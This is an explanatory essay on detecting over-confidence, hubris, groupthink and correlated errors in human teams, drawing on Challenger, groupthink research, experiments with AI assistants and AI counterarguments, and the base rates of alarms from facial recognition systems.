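A monitor can detect over-confidence from fairly few forecasts. Suppose engineers give 90 per cent ranges for 20 separate measurements, such as how far each of 20 bearings will have worn by the next inspection. If the engineers are well calibrated, about two of the ranges should miss the true value. A monitor that flags any team with six or more misses will catch 98 per cent of teams whose ranges are right only half the time, and wrongly flag about 1 per cent of well-calibrated teams. These figures assume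 that one miss doesn't make another more likely.

A poor score on bearings may still be a weak guide to how well the same engineers judge a launch. In a research poster, Sophia Li (2024) compared people's over-confidence in forecasting baseball, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights. Overestimation and overplacement were not stable from task to task. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how the researcher elicits it, but different measures of it agreed less than they would if they all measured one trait. An employer would therefore do best to score forecasts about the work in question.

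### Scoring a team's stated confidence

Decisions to go ahead with an operation usually come with a single probability, such as a 99 per cent chance of success. Moore and Healy point out that overestimation and overprecision can't be told apart in yes-or-no questions like this. The distinction hardly matters for safety, because either way the team underestimates the chance of failure.

A monitor can check calibration, the match between a person's stated confidence and how often they are right. It groups judgements by stated confidence and counts how many in each group were correct. Gross over-confidence shows up after a small number of judgements. The supervisor in the control room was right only seven times in ten when he was 95 per cent sure. If those were ten separate occasions, a well-calibrated person would make three or more errors in only about one of every 90 such sets of ten.

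Smaller errors take longer to detect. A team that states 99 per cent confidence on each of 200 go decisions should see about two failures. If it sees eight, its success rate is 96 per cent, and a well-calibrated team would do that badly only about one time in 1,000. That is strong evidence of over-confidence, provided the failures are independent. If six of the eight came from one bad batch of valves, those six may reflect a single misjudgement, and the evidence is much weaker.

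The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reduces such a record to one number. For each forecast, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the average squared difference:

B = (1/n) Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The team with eight failures scores

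(192 × 0.01² + 8 × 0.99²) / 200 = 0.0393.

If the team had stated the accurate figure of 96 per cent each time, it would have scored 0.0384. Over-confidence therefore accounts for only 0.0009 of its actual Brier score, and the rest reflects how risky the work was. This can make the total score misleading. A team that claims 99.9 per cent and succeeds 99 per cent of the time scores about 0.01, far better than a team that accurately claims 96 per cent, although it underestimates its risk tenfold. A monitor that ranked teams by Brier score would mostly penalise those with dangerous jobs, so it should use the calibration figures instead.

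### Disasters are too rare to score

When the failure is a catastrophe, there may be none to count. If the chance of disaster on each trial is p, the chance of n trials without a disaster is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, the same upper limit on risk as for the plant's diagnostic software earlier.

A team that claims a risk of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support the claim. At one operation a day, that would take 82 years.

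The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the presidential commission that investigated, and wrote an appendix to its report. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. Feynman noted that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

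NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle. By the 3/n rule, that record showed only that the risk per flight was probably below one in eight. If the engineers were right, 24 clean flights in a row had a 79 per cent chance of happening, so the record was only weak evidence against their figure. A monitor that kept Brier scores would have ranked the managers above the engineers, because the forecaster who gives the lowest risk scores best until a failure occurs. The chance of a loss within 25 flights was about 1 in 4,000 on the managers' figure and more than one in five on the engineers', so the loss of the 25th flight was the first clear evidence that the managers were over-confident.

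Two comparisons were possible before the accident, one of them with other rockets. Feynman describes a study by the range safety officer, who found that 121 of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

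The other comparison is between estimates of the failure risk of the shuttle's main engines. NASA management claimed 1 in 100,000, the manufacturer's engineers said 1 in 10,000, and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre estimated 1 in 300. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. When estimates differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one is badly wrong, and a monitor could report that on the first day without knowing which. Collecting such estimates privately would cost very little, but the method fails when everyone gives the same wrong figure.

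### Looking for hubris in speech

In 2009 David Owen, a doctor and former British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed that holding power can bring on a personality disorder they named hubris syndrome. The Psychologist, a British magazine, quotes them calling it "a disorder of the possession of power", especially power that comes with overwhelming success and lasts for years with little constraint.

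Owen explained in The Psychologist that, of the 14 proposed symptoms of hubris syndrome, seven are also criteria for narcissistic personality disorder and two belong to other recognised disorders. The remaining five are identifying oneself with the nation or organisation; using the royal "we"; an unshakable belief that history or God will vindicate one; restlessness, recklessness and impulsiveness; and moral certainty that overrides practicalities, cost and outcome. A diagnosis requires at least three symptoms, including at least one of those five.

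Those rules allow 280 different minimal sets of three symptoms, and two people could both qualify without sharing any. The syndrome is not in the standard psychiatric classifications. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, makes a sympathetic case for it and finds considerable evidence that it can develop after years in power, but describes some of the criteria as complex blends of symptoms. The criteria, which include identifying oneself with the nation, also suit heads of government better than a night-shift supervisor.

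Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues (2014), in *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome*, argued that four of the syndrome's symptoms should affect a speaker's choice of words: the royal "we", excessive confidence, exaggerated self-belief and a sense of answering only to God or history. To test this, they compared two British prime ministers said to meet the criteria, Margaret Thatcher and Tony Blair, with one who did not, John Major. Thatcher and Blair used "we" more, relative to "I", in the periods when their behaviour showed other signs of hubris.

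The comparison involves only three people, who also differed in party, decade and the crises they faced. Owen and Davidson published their diagnoses after all three had left office, when people already knew how the wars and the resignations had turned out, and Owen later co-authored the language study. The study may describe how two leaders already judged hubristic spoke, but it doesn't show that anyone could have identified them as hubristic at the time.

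Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, tried the same marker in Hungarian. They analysed 454 mostly unscripted parliamentary replies and interventions by four Hungarian prime ministers between 1998 and 2018. Viktor Orbán and Ferenc Gyurcsány, who each served more than one term, both shifted from "I" towards "we". The share of "we" among Orbán's first-person pronouns rose from 42 per cent in his first term to 57 per cent in his second. Gyurcsány's rose from 23 to 54 per cent, although his first-term figure rests on only 26 pronouns. Verb endings, which also mark person in Hungarian, showed the same shift.

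Comparing each man with himself in the same chamber is an improvement. But Magyari and colleagues had no separate measure of hubris for each term, and they took the rise in "we" as a likely sign of it. A prime minister in a second term also has a government's record to defend, and would naturally say "we" when defending it. The hypothesis had singled out Orbán because of his conduct in power, so here too the researchers knew in advance whom they expected to show signs of hubris.

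These problems also affect machine learning. *Identifying linguistic markers of CEO hubris* used media interviews with ten chief executives. Researchers and journalists had already described five of them as hubristic: Steve Jobs, Howard Schultz, Elon Musk, Jamie Dimon and Travis Kalanick. The other five, Jeff Bezos, Mark Parker, Robert Iger, Michael Bloomberg and John Chambers, counted as non-hubristic because each appeared in at least two rankings of successful, popular or philanthropic leaders. The labels therefore reflected reputation, and partly success, so a program that predicted them perfectly might be detecting good press rather than a lack of hubris.

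The first test used 17 categories of words, such as pronouns and verbs, taken from *Linguistic Markers of CEO Hubris* (Akstinaite, Robinson and Sadler-Smith, 2019). Five machine-learning programs classified between 10 and 50 per cent of cases correctly, no better than chance. The researchers then dropped the categories that differed least between the two groups, and accuracy rose to between 50 and 80 per cent. In a second test, the programs could use any of the 1,645 different words in the interviews. After software picked out the most useful words, accuracy was between 63 and 85 per cent.

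In both tests, the researchers chose features because they separated these ten executives, then measured accuracy on the same ten. This inflates the result and doesn't show how well the features would work on other executives. The researchers acknowledge that testing on new data would be the best check, but they had too little data to do it. The selected words included "million", "creative" and "money", which may reflect what interviewers asked about. They also included many negative words, such as "can't" and "doesn't". The researchers had not predicted this and could only guess that these words marked the start of a leader's decline.

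Newer methods can find finer differences in language, but they depend just as much on the labels. *Detecting Narcissistic Personality Disorder Traits on Forums* tested models that convert a text into numbers representing its meaning. These models reliably separated posts that psychiatrists had labelled as showing narcissistic traits from other posts. But the words a simpler program relied on changed with the design of the experiment, and some reflected how members of a narcissism forum talk about themselves. Expert labels are better than reputations, but someone who discusses his narcissism in a support group is unlikely to talk like an executive who sees nothing wrong.

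A fair test would score leaders' speech while their decisions were still open and seal the scores until the outcomes were known. None of these studies did that, so hindsight could account for most of their findings, because a gamble that would have looked bold had it succeeded looks hubristic once it fails. The evidence does not justify stopping an operation because of how its leader talks.

### Evidence that arrives before the accident

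Feynman's appendix describes better signs of over-confidence, which were in NASA's technical records. Each of the shuttle's booster rockets had joints sealed by rubber O-rings, which were not supposed to erode at all. When rings came back from earlier flights eroded to a depth of a third of their radius, officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because a ring in an experiment had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge. The bridge would not have a safety factor of three, because the crack shows that the design has already failed.

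The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called this process the normalisation of deviance. In her account, engineers and managers analysed each anomaly, judged it acceptable and recorded the judgement, and each acceptance became the baseline for the next. They were mostly following the rules. A monitor designed to detect arrogance in their meetings would probably have missed the problem, because much of what they said was careful technical discussion.

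A monitor that compared each year's rules with the original ones could have done better. For example, the certification rule for the engine turbine blades was loosened in three steps, each of which left a written trace before the accident. To certify an engine for a given running time, NASA at first required two sample engines to run twice that long without failure. It then applied the rule to separate parts instead of whole engines. When blades cracked, it set their limit at 1,375 seconds, the running time at which inspectors had first found cracks, which removed the margin. Finally, it was argued that a crack was not a failure and that only a broken blade should count.

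Loosening a limit can be justified, since engineers may have learned that the original was too strict. Feynman mentions that the Federal Aviation Administration was considering rules that would allow for the time a crack takes to grow, but only with careful analysis, proven models and thoroughly tested materials. So the monitor would need to check whether a new limit came with new evidence. Feynman found the opposite habit in the shuttle's flight software, where an independent group tested the programs as a hostile customer might and treated any error as very serious. The same check would therefore have flagged the boosters and engines but passed the software team, a clearer distinction than any of the speech studies achieved.

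Forecasts recorded before each test would provide further evidence. The shuttle engineers could have written down a range for O-ring erosion before each launch and checked it against the recovered boosters, whereas nobody could score the claim that a shuttle would be lost once in 100,000 flights. Their mathematical model of erosion was fitted to data in which some points were twice the predicted value and others half. A 90 per cent range that reflected this scatter would have been wide enough to alarm anyone relying on the safety factor. Written forecasts would also guard against mistaken certainty like that of the programmers who handed over faulty code.

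Overruled warnings are the closest measure of hubris as defined here, because the definition includes contempt for warnings. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in the cold, and their managers overruled them. A raw count of such cases would be misleading, because managers have to overrule some warnings to operate at all. A more useful measure is the share of overruled warnings that later inspections or tests prove right. If a manager rejects 20 warnings and later evidence supports 12 of them, the monitor can report that to his superiors without labelling him hubristic. But the monitor can only count written warnings, and people learn to stop writing them when their manager treats them with contempt.

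## Can groupthink and uniform judgement be detected?

People who stop putting their warnings in writing may still have doubts. If groupthink is keeping them quiet, it should leave traces in the way the team talks. Uniform judgement may leave none, because nobody has doubts to hide. To detect it, an employer has to compare the members' separate judgements with the right answers.

### Janis's model

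Irving Janis introduced the idea of groupthink in 1971 to explain American policy disasters. His cases were the failure to prepare for the attack on Pearl Harbor, the escalation of the wars in Korea and Vietnam, and the failed landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. He later added the Watergate cover-up. He compared these failures with two decisions he considered sound, the Marshall Plan for rebuilding Europe and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. In his model, certain conditions make a group too eager to agree, and this eagerness produces symptoms that lead the group to decide badly.

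| Stage | What Janis listed |
|---|---|
| Conditions | A close-knit group; isolation from outside experts; a leader who promotes his own view; no methodical way of deciding; members of similar background and outlook; stress from a threat, with little hope of a better plan than the leader's; low self-esteem after recent failures |
| Symptoms | An illusion of invulnerability; explaining away warnings; belief in the group's own morality; stereotyped views of opponents; pressure on dissenters; self-censorship; an illusion of unanimity; "mindguards", who shield the group from unwelcome information |
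| Decision defects | Too few alternatives; too little thought about goals; no second look at the favoured plan; no second look at rejected plans; a poor search for information; bias in weighing it; no contingency plan |

Janis reserved the term "groupthink" for cases where practically all the symptoms are present, along with the conditions that lead to it and the defects in decision-making that result (quoted in *Groupthink*, Aldag's 2022 critical essay for The Psychologist). He also confined the theory to very stressful decisions, so most of a quiet night shift in a control room would fall outside it.

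### What the tests found

Researchers have cited Janis's groupthink theory far more often than they have tested it. In *Beyond Fiasco*, Aldag and Fuller (1993) counted more than 700 citations of his work in three and a half years. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) found fewer than two dozen empirical studies.

The most rigorous study of historical cases is *Assessing political group dynamics* (Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues, 1992). The researchers used a Q-sort, in which a rater sorts a fixed set of statements about a group from least to most typical of it. They applied it to accounts of ten political decisions and compared each result with the patterns that ideal cases of groupthink and of careful deliberation would produce. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) reports that the sorting confirmed Janis's classification of all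 seven of his cases.

The accounts were written after the outcome of each decision was known, so hindsight may have made the failures look more like groupthink. But hindsight can't explain everything. Two of the three added cases were the American operation to free the crew of the *Mayaguez*, a ship seized by Cambodia, and the attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. Both had disappointing outcomes, yet both groups looked more careful than conformist. A group can deliberate well and still fail, so a monitor should not learn to recognise groupthink from failures alone.

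Tetlock and colleagues also tested the causal links Janis proposed. Faults in a group's structure and procedures, such as isolation or a domineering leader, were strongly linked to excessive agreement-seeking, which was in turn linked to the symptoms of groupthink and to defects in decision-making. But neither the stress of the situation nor the closeness of the group, which Janis had considered a necessary condition, predicted agreement-seeking well.

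Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Esser found weak or no support for an effect of closeness, and in one experiment the members of less close groups censored themselves more. The evidence on leadership was fairly consistent. Groups whose leaders pushed a solution early proposed fewer alternatives and tended to adopt the leader's choice, although in one study their members privately agreed with it less. However, Turner and Pratkanis note that few of these experiments showed that the groups made worse decisions. Aldag describes a later test of 23 predictions from the model, which found support for two and significant results in the opposite direction for seven.

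In *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, Choi and Kim (1999) surveyed 108 employees in 30 teams at five large companies, the sort of teams an employer might want to monitor. They asked each team about a crisis it had faced in the past year, and covered six of Janis's eight symptoms of groupthink. If groupthink is a single condition, teams that score high on one symptom should tend to score high on the others. On a standard measure of this consistency, where the maximum is 1 and about 0.7 is usually acceptable, the six symptoms scored 0.25.

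The symptoms fell into two clusters. The first was pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and explaining away warnings. Teams that reported more of these symptoms also reported more decision defects (a correlation of 0.44). The second was the illusions of invulnerability and unanimity and the belief in the group's morality. Teams with more of these reported fewer defects and better performance (a correlation of 0.47 with performance).

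These are members' own recollections, and people whose team came through a crisis may well remember it as more united than it was. Choi and Kim call the two-cluster result tentative, because they had not predicted it and the second cluster was not very internally consistent. It is still a serious warning for anyone building a detector. A program that added up all of Janis's symptoms would combine signs that point in opposite directions, and one that flagged united, confident teams might mostly flag good ones.

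### Training a detector on a disputed idea

Training a program to recognise groupthink would require experts to label records of meetings, and they would first have to agree on what counts as groupthink. Turner and Pratkanis found no published evidence for either a strict reading of the theory, in which groupthink requires every condition, or an additive one, in which it grows with the number of conditions. They thought the research better fitted a looser reading, in which the effects depend on which conditions occur together. A detector would almost never raise an alarm under the strict reading, but could flag most teams that agree under a loose one.

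It would be more sensible to look for particular faults without deciding whether they add up to groupthink. Esser describes a study of 19 international crises handled by American presidents and their advisers. The more of Janis's seven decision defects the researchers found, the worse the outcome tended to be for American interests. Several of these defects are fairly concrete. A program or a colleague could record whether the leader announced a preference before anyone else spoke, how many alternatives the team discussed and whether it made a plan for failure. The leader can correct each of these during the meeting, but no one can do that with a general finding of groupthink.

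### What software can learn from a team's talk

Software can transcribe a recording, showing who made each remark and when, and label each remark as a proposal, question, objection or agreement. It can then calculate each member's share of the talking, how soon positions converge and how many objections get a reply, but these figures are hard to interpret.

Pressure on a junior member doesn't always produce silence. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, put three "seniors" and one "junior" in each online discussion and gave the seniors a say over the junior's pay. Juniors sent about as many messages as seniors, yet about 80 per cent of the groups' decisions matched what the seniors wanted. Message counts can therefore look balanced when influence is not, but the result doesn't prove groupthink,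 because the seniors would have won any vote three to one.

Quick agreement is just as ambiguous, because it may mean that the evidence is clear. If two independent gauges show the tank draining, four competent people should agree within a minute, and a monitor that forced a debate would waste time they need. Longley and Pruitt, in an earlier critique of Janis cited by Choi and Kim, argued that agreement does harm only when it comes before the group has considered the critical options. To apply that test, a monitor would need to know which options were critical. Counting replies to objections has a similar weakness, because a reply such as "That gauge always sticks" would be counted whether or not it was true.

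Measuring communication in general is not enough to detect groupthink. The University of Pennsylvania's *Team Communication Toolkit* is free software that extracts more than 160 features from a text conversation in a few minutes. Its developers say that researchers have not agreed on what effective communication is. Some studies define it by how willingly people share ideas, others by timeliness, openness or positive language. A team affected by groupthink could score very well on positive language. Users have to interpret the features themselves, so the toolkit comes with no accuracy figure for detecting a bad decision.

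At MIT, Kim and Shah studied a more definite question, whether the members of a team leave a meeting with the same understanding of what they decided. *Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions* used recordings of four-person teams designing a remote control. After each meeting, every member had written a summary of the decisions. Two people compared the summaries on 140 points of discussion and found that the members agreed on 93 and at least one differed on the other 47.

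Kim and Shah's program analyzed the sequence of moves on each point discussed, such as offering an option while the team was still sharing information, making a proposal after full discussion or committing to one. It also used nods and shakes of the head, but not the subject of the conversation. Kim and Shah trained one statistical model on discussions that ended in a shared understanding and another on those that did not, then assigned each new discussion to the model under which its sequence was more likely.

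The best version was right 64.2 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 66.4 per cent a program would have scored by always predicting a shared understanding and never raising an alarm. The trained program caught 55.3 per cent of the misunderstandings and wrongly flagged 31.1 per cent of the sound discussions, which on these 140 points means about 26 correct alarms and 29 false ones. Misunderstandings were therefore present in 47 per cent of the flagged discussions, compared with 34 per cent of all discussions. That might justify asking the team to go over the point again, but hardly anything more drastic.

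This result came from transcripts in which people had already marked the topics, the types of remark and the head movements. Live software would make mistakes in all three. A modern language model might do better by reading what people said, but it would be simpler for a team leader to have each member write a summary at the end of any important meeting, which is how Kim and Shah established the right answers. Shared understanding also doesn't protect a team against groupthink, since every member may fully understand a bad decision.

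A paper for NATO tracks teams without using the content of speech at all. In *An AI Manager System to Mitigate Coordination Challenges for Distributed Human-Machine Teaming*, Cooke, Gorman and Liljenstolpe describe a simulated space mission with eight people playing parts such as astronauts and mission control. Sensors recorded who was talking to whom, the positions of vehicles and the heart rhythms of two participants. The software combined these into one overall state for each second, and measured how varied the states were over the last 60 seconds by their entropy:

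H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where *p* is the share of the window spent in each state. If the team stays in one state for the whole minute, H is 0, and if it divides the minute equally among four states, H is 2. A sudden rise suggests that the team has left its routine and is reorganising.

The researchers inserted surprises, including an asteroid strike and an astronaut who came loose during a spacewalk. In one run the team responded promptly, and in another it delayed or temporarily ignored the problem. The measure rose and settled sooner in the prompt run. This could help a monitor, because a team that carries on with its routine after a serious warning may have a problem, whatever its members say. But the eight participants were following a script that told them when to respond well or badly. Cooke and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and give no accuracy figure. They also found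 that turning such measurements into useful advice takes separate work for each setting. They envisage a system that suggests corrections to people, not one that stops the mission.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

Uniform judgement is easier to define than groupthink because it is a statistical property of a team's errors. Suppose a plant averages five engineers' estimates of how fast a tank is leaking. If the engineers' errors are unrelated, some estimates will be too high and others too low, and much of the error will cancel out. If the engineers all trained on the same faulty simulator, their estimates will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging will help very little.

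The correlation between two members' errors, *r*, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. If each estimate has an error variance of σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the average of *n* estimates has an error variance of

σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of *m* fully independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

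m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With five people and r = 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more people with the same training would hardly help, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which is about 1.7 here. Two people whose errors were unrelated would give a higher figure, 2.

The effect on safety can be larger than this suggests, because disasters often happen only when everyone misses the same thing. Suppose each of five people has a 20 per cent chance of missing a leak. If their errors are independent, all five will miss about one leak in 3,000. If they effectively share a single judgement 60 per cent of the time and judge independently otherwise, which also gives a correlation of 0.6, all five will miss about one leak in eight.

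An employer can estimate *r* by planting errors and having each person look for them alone. If two engineers each miss 20 faults out of 100, and their errors are unrelated, they should miss about four of the same faults. If they miss 14 of the same faults, the correlation is about 0.6. This estimate is rough, and it depends on the type of fault. Engineers' errors may be unrelated when they check valves but correlated when they check gauges. The employer has to run the test before an emergency, because nobody can calculate a correlation from one incident.

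The separate written diagnoses in the control-room example could distinguish shared error from groupthink, depending on when members write them. Esser describes Clark McCauley's reanalysis of Janis's cases, which counted six groupthink decisions. In two of them, members agreed in public but disagreed in private. In the other four, they had come to believe the group's position, so asking them privately afterwards would have revealed no dissent. A monitor would therefore need each member's written view from both before and after the discussion. If the views differ beforehand, match in the meeting and differ again afterwards, the members were probably complying. If they differ beforehand but match in the meeting and afterwards, someone has changed people's minds, perhaps with a good argument. If they match from the start, either the evidence is clear or the team shares an error, and only an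 independent check of the tank can show which.

### A shared AI assistant

A team that consults one language model has a common source of error, but whether this makes its judgements more alike depends on how often people follow the model. A simple calculation shows why. Let r₀ be the correlation between the engineers' errors without any assistant. Each engineer then accepts the assistant's diagnosis with probability *a*, and otherwise relies on his or her own judgement. If the assistant is wrong as often as the engineers, but its errors are unrelated to theirs, the new correlation is

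r = a² + (1 − a)²r₀.

The first term covers cases where both engineers follow the assistant and so make the same errors. The second covers cases where neither follows it. When only one does, their errors are unrelated.

Five engineers with r₀ = 0.3 are equivalent to 2.3 independent judges. If each accepts the assistant's diagnosis a fifth of the time, the correlation falls to 0.23 and they are equivalent to 2.6, because the assistant adds a different perspective. If each accepts it four-fifths of the time, the correlation rises to 0.65 and they are equivalent to only 1.4. With these numbers, the assistant makes the team more uniform once people follow it more than 46 per cent of the time. A more accurate assistant would reduce the total number of errors, but the whole team would still share the assistant's remaining errors.

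*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence for both effects. One study found that groups rely on an AI's decisions more than individuals do, which would raise the correlation. Another found that heavy exposure to AI-generated ideas made people's ideas more varied collectively, though it didn't make individuals more creative. Variety in brainstorming is only indirect evidence about errors, because people can propose many different plans and all overlook the same danger. An employer could test for the effect directly by giving a crew similar sets of planted faults with and without the assistant, and checking whether the engineers' misses overlap more when they use it. The monitor would be worth testing the same way, because it may share the crew's blind spots if it uses the same model as the assistant.

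### Software that argues back

A system that detects signs of too much agreement can express disagreement, which is much milder than stopping the work. The 2026 experiment with seniors and juniors tested two ways of doing this. In it, 96 people in 24 groups of four decided which employee to promote and which contractor to hire. Their instructions encouraged seniors to prefer the safe choice and juniors the bold one. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it.

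In half the groups, a language model posted a counterargument after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel. Lee and colleagues expected it to protect juniors by hiding that anyone in the group disagreed. The table gives the juniors' average results, with ratings out of seven.

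| Juniors' results | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI also relays the junior's dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (feeling safe to disagree) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.8 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

Counterarguments made juniors more satisfied but did not make them feel safer, though some participants said the counterarguments made the atmosphere more open. Relaying dissent made juniors feel distinctly less safe. Lee and colleagues also report that it increased participation, but the evidence is weak. Juniors wrote longer messages but not more of them, and the difference was no longer significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

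Interviews suggest the relay failed because juniors saw their own arguments appear under the AI's name and then saw the seniors disregard them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." With only 12 juniors in each AI condition, the averages are imprecise. The 2025 paper reports the counterargument result for 12 groups, with the same junior safety score to two decimal places, so it probably describes the same groups and shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The tasks had no correct answer, so the experiment shows how people felt about AI dissent but not whether it led to better decisions.

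The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that people respond differently to dissent when they think the dissenter doesn't mean it. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. One apparent member of the group argued for a higher sum than the rest. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others heard the same arguments but believed the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of this kind, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view. In the paper's own experiment, authentic dissent produced more and better solutions than any of three forms of devil's advocacy, including one in which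 the advocate was known to believe the position.

This helps explain why the relay failed. The junior really did disagree, but the software presented the disagreement as coming from a machine whose job was to disagree, which removed much of what makes dissent effective. In an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth argues that a majority draws its power from being unanimous, and that a single challenger can free others to think for themselves even when the challenger is wrong. An employer who wants a junior engineer's doubts to count would do better to ask everyone for a private written view before the leader speaks, which would also show a hesitant engineer whether he was really alone.

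However, a machine's objection can be based on evidence rather than staged. A language model that posts a counterargument after every eighth message does so whether or not the group has made a mistake, and people soon learn this. But if a monitor points out that the tank has lost four centimetres of water in the past hour, the crew can check by reading the gauge. They would not have to decide whether the objection is sincere. Neither Nemeth's experiments nor the one with seniors and juniors tested this kind of objection.

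## How often would an alarm about a team be right, and when is a halt worth its cost?

An alarm about a crew's complacency can't be checked against a gauge, so the employer has to decide how far to trust the monitor. That depends on the monitor's sensitivity (the share of complacent periods it flags), its false-alarm rate (the share of sound periods it flags by mistake) and the base rate (how often the crew is complacent). When complacency is rare, most alarms will be false even if the monitor is accurate.

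### One hundred shifts

Suppose a monitor assesses the control room crew in ten-minute windows over 100 eight-hour shifts, or 4,800 windows in total. The crew is complacent in 1 per cent of them, or 48. The monitor catches 90 per cent of the complacent windows and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones, which would be better than most of the laboratory systems described earlier.

It will flag 43 of the 48 complacent windows. It will also flag 5 per cent of the 4,752 sound windows, or 238. That makes 281 alarms, nearly three a shift, of which about 15 per cent are right. In general, if *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false-alarm rate and *b* the base rate, the chance that an alarm is right is

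p = sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

An alarm still raises the estimated chance that the crew is complacent from 1 per cent to 15 per cent. That is a good reason to check on the crew, but a weak reason to assume it is at fault.

The employer could require a second signal to agree before the monitor raises an alarm. The table's figures for this option apply only if the second signal has the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as the first, and its errors are unrelated to the first signal's.

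| Windows in which the crew is complacent | True alarms, one signal | False alarms, one signal | Alarms that are right, one signal | Alarms that are right, two signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 432 | 216 | 67% | 97% |
| 1% | 43 | 238 | 15% | 77% |
| 0.1% | 4 | 240 | 2% | 24% |

At the 1 per cent base rate, the second signal cuts false alarms from 238 to 12, but the monitor misses nine complacent windows instead of five. The drop in false alarms is much smaller if the same conditions cause them in both signals. For example, a batch of easy work could shorten both the time an operator spends on each item and the time she spends looking at it. If the second signal repeats 40 per cent of the first signal's false alarms, 95 remain, and only 29 per cent of alarms are right.

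### Faces in a crowd

Dietterich gives a real example of the problem in his note, from face recognition. South Wales Police used cameras at 15 public events to compare passers-by with a watchlist. The system produced 234 correct matches and 2,451 false ones, which he calls a "false alarm rate of 91.3%". That figure is the share of alerts that were false, whereas the false-alarm rate defined above is the share of innocent faces that the system flagged. Calculating that rate requires the number of faces scanned. If the cameras scanned 250,000 faces, it would be about 1 per cent.

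*An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (Davies, Innes and Dawson, 2018) reports that the force had no way to count scanned faces at its earliest deployments. Dietterich wrote that the police "caught" 234 people, but across the events that Davies and colleagues studied, operators confirmed 144 of 2,900 alerts as correct matches and officers made 18 arrests. Some watchlists included people the police did not plan to arrest, including officers added to test the system.

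The system gave each pair of faces a similarity score from 0 to 1 and raised an alert above a threshold the police could change. At the 2017 Champions League final the threshold was 0.55, and operators confirmed only 78 of 2,632 alerts. At an Elvis festival the police raised it to 0.60 and used better photographs, and operators confirmed 11 of 18. The police then lowered the threshold to 0.57 for the next event because they had received so few alerts. They didn't know how many people on the list had walked past unnoticed, so they couldn't tell how much sensitivity they had lost by raising the threshold.

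False alerts were also concentrated on certain people. At the final, 15 people on the watchlist accounted for more than a quarter of all alerts, mostly because the police had poor photographs of them. A team monitor might similarly keep flagging an operator with heavy eyelids, and five alarms about him in one night would be only slightly stronger evidence than a single alarm.

At three rugby matches in 2018, operators judged 22 alerts correct, but police officers who stopped the people concerned and checked their identities found that seven were wrong. A supervisor has no similarly simple way to check whether an alarm about complacency is right.

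Police systems have improved since then. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* (2025) reports that incorrect alerts in South Wales had fallen to zero by 2022. The news site Wales 247 reports that by August 2025 the force had gone six years and more than 80 deployments without an incorrect alert. So a system that starts with mostly false alerts can become reliable. Davies and colleagues credited the early gains to a new algorithm, better photographs and more experienced operators.

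Two recent results from London show why the base rate still matters. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the force's system wrongly flagged ten people in a year while scanning more than three million faces, a rate of 0.0003 per cent. South West Londoner, a local news site, puts the false share of the force's alerts at 0.56 per cent in 2025, down from 87.5 per cent in 2020. *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), in which the campaign group Big Brother Watch summarises a newspaper report, says the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got one alert, which was false. The error rate per face was also about 0.0003 per cent, but the false share of alerts was 100 per cent.

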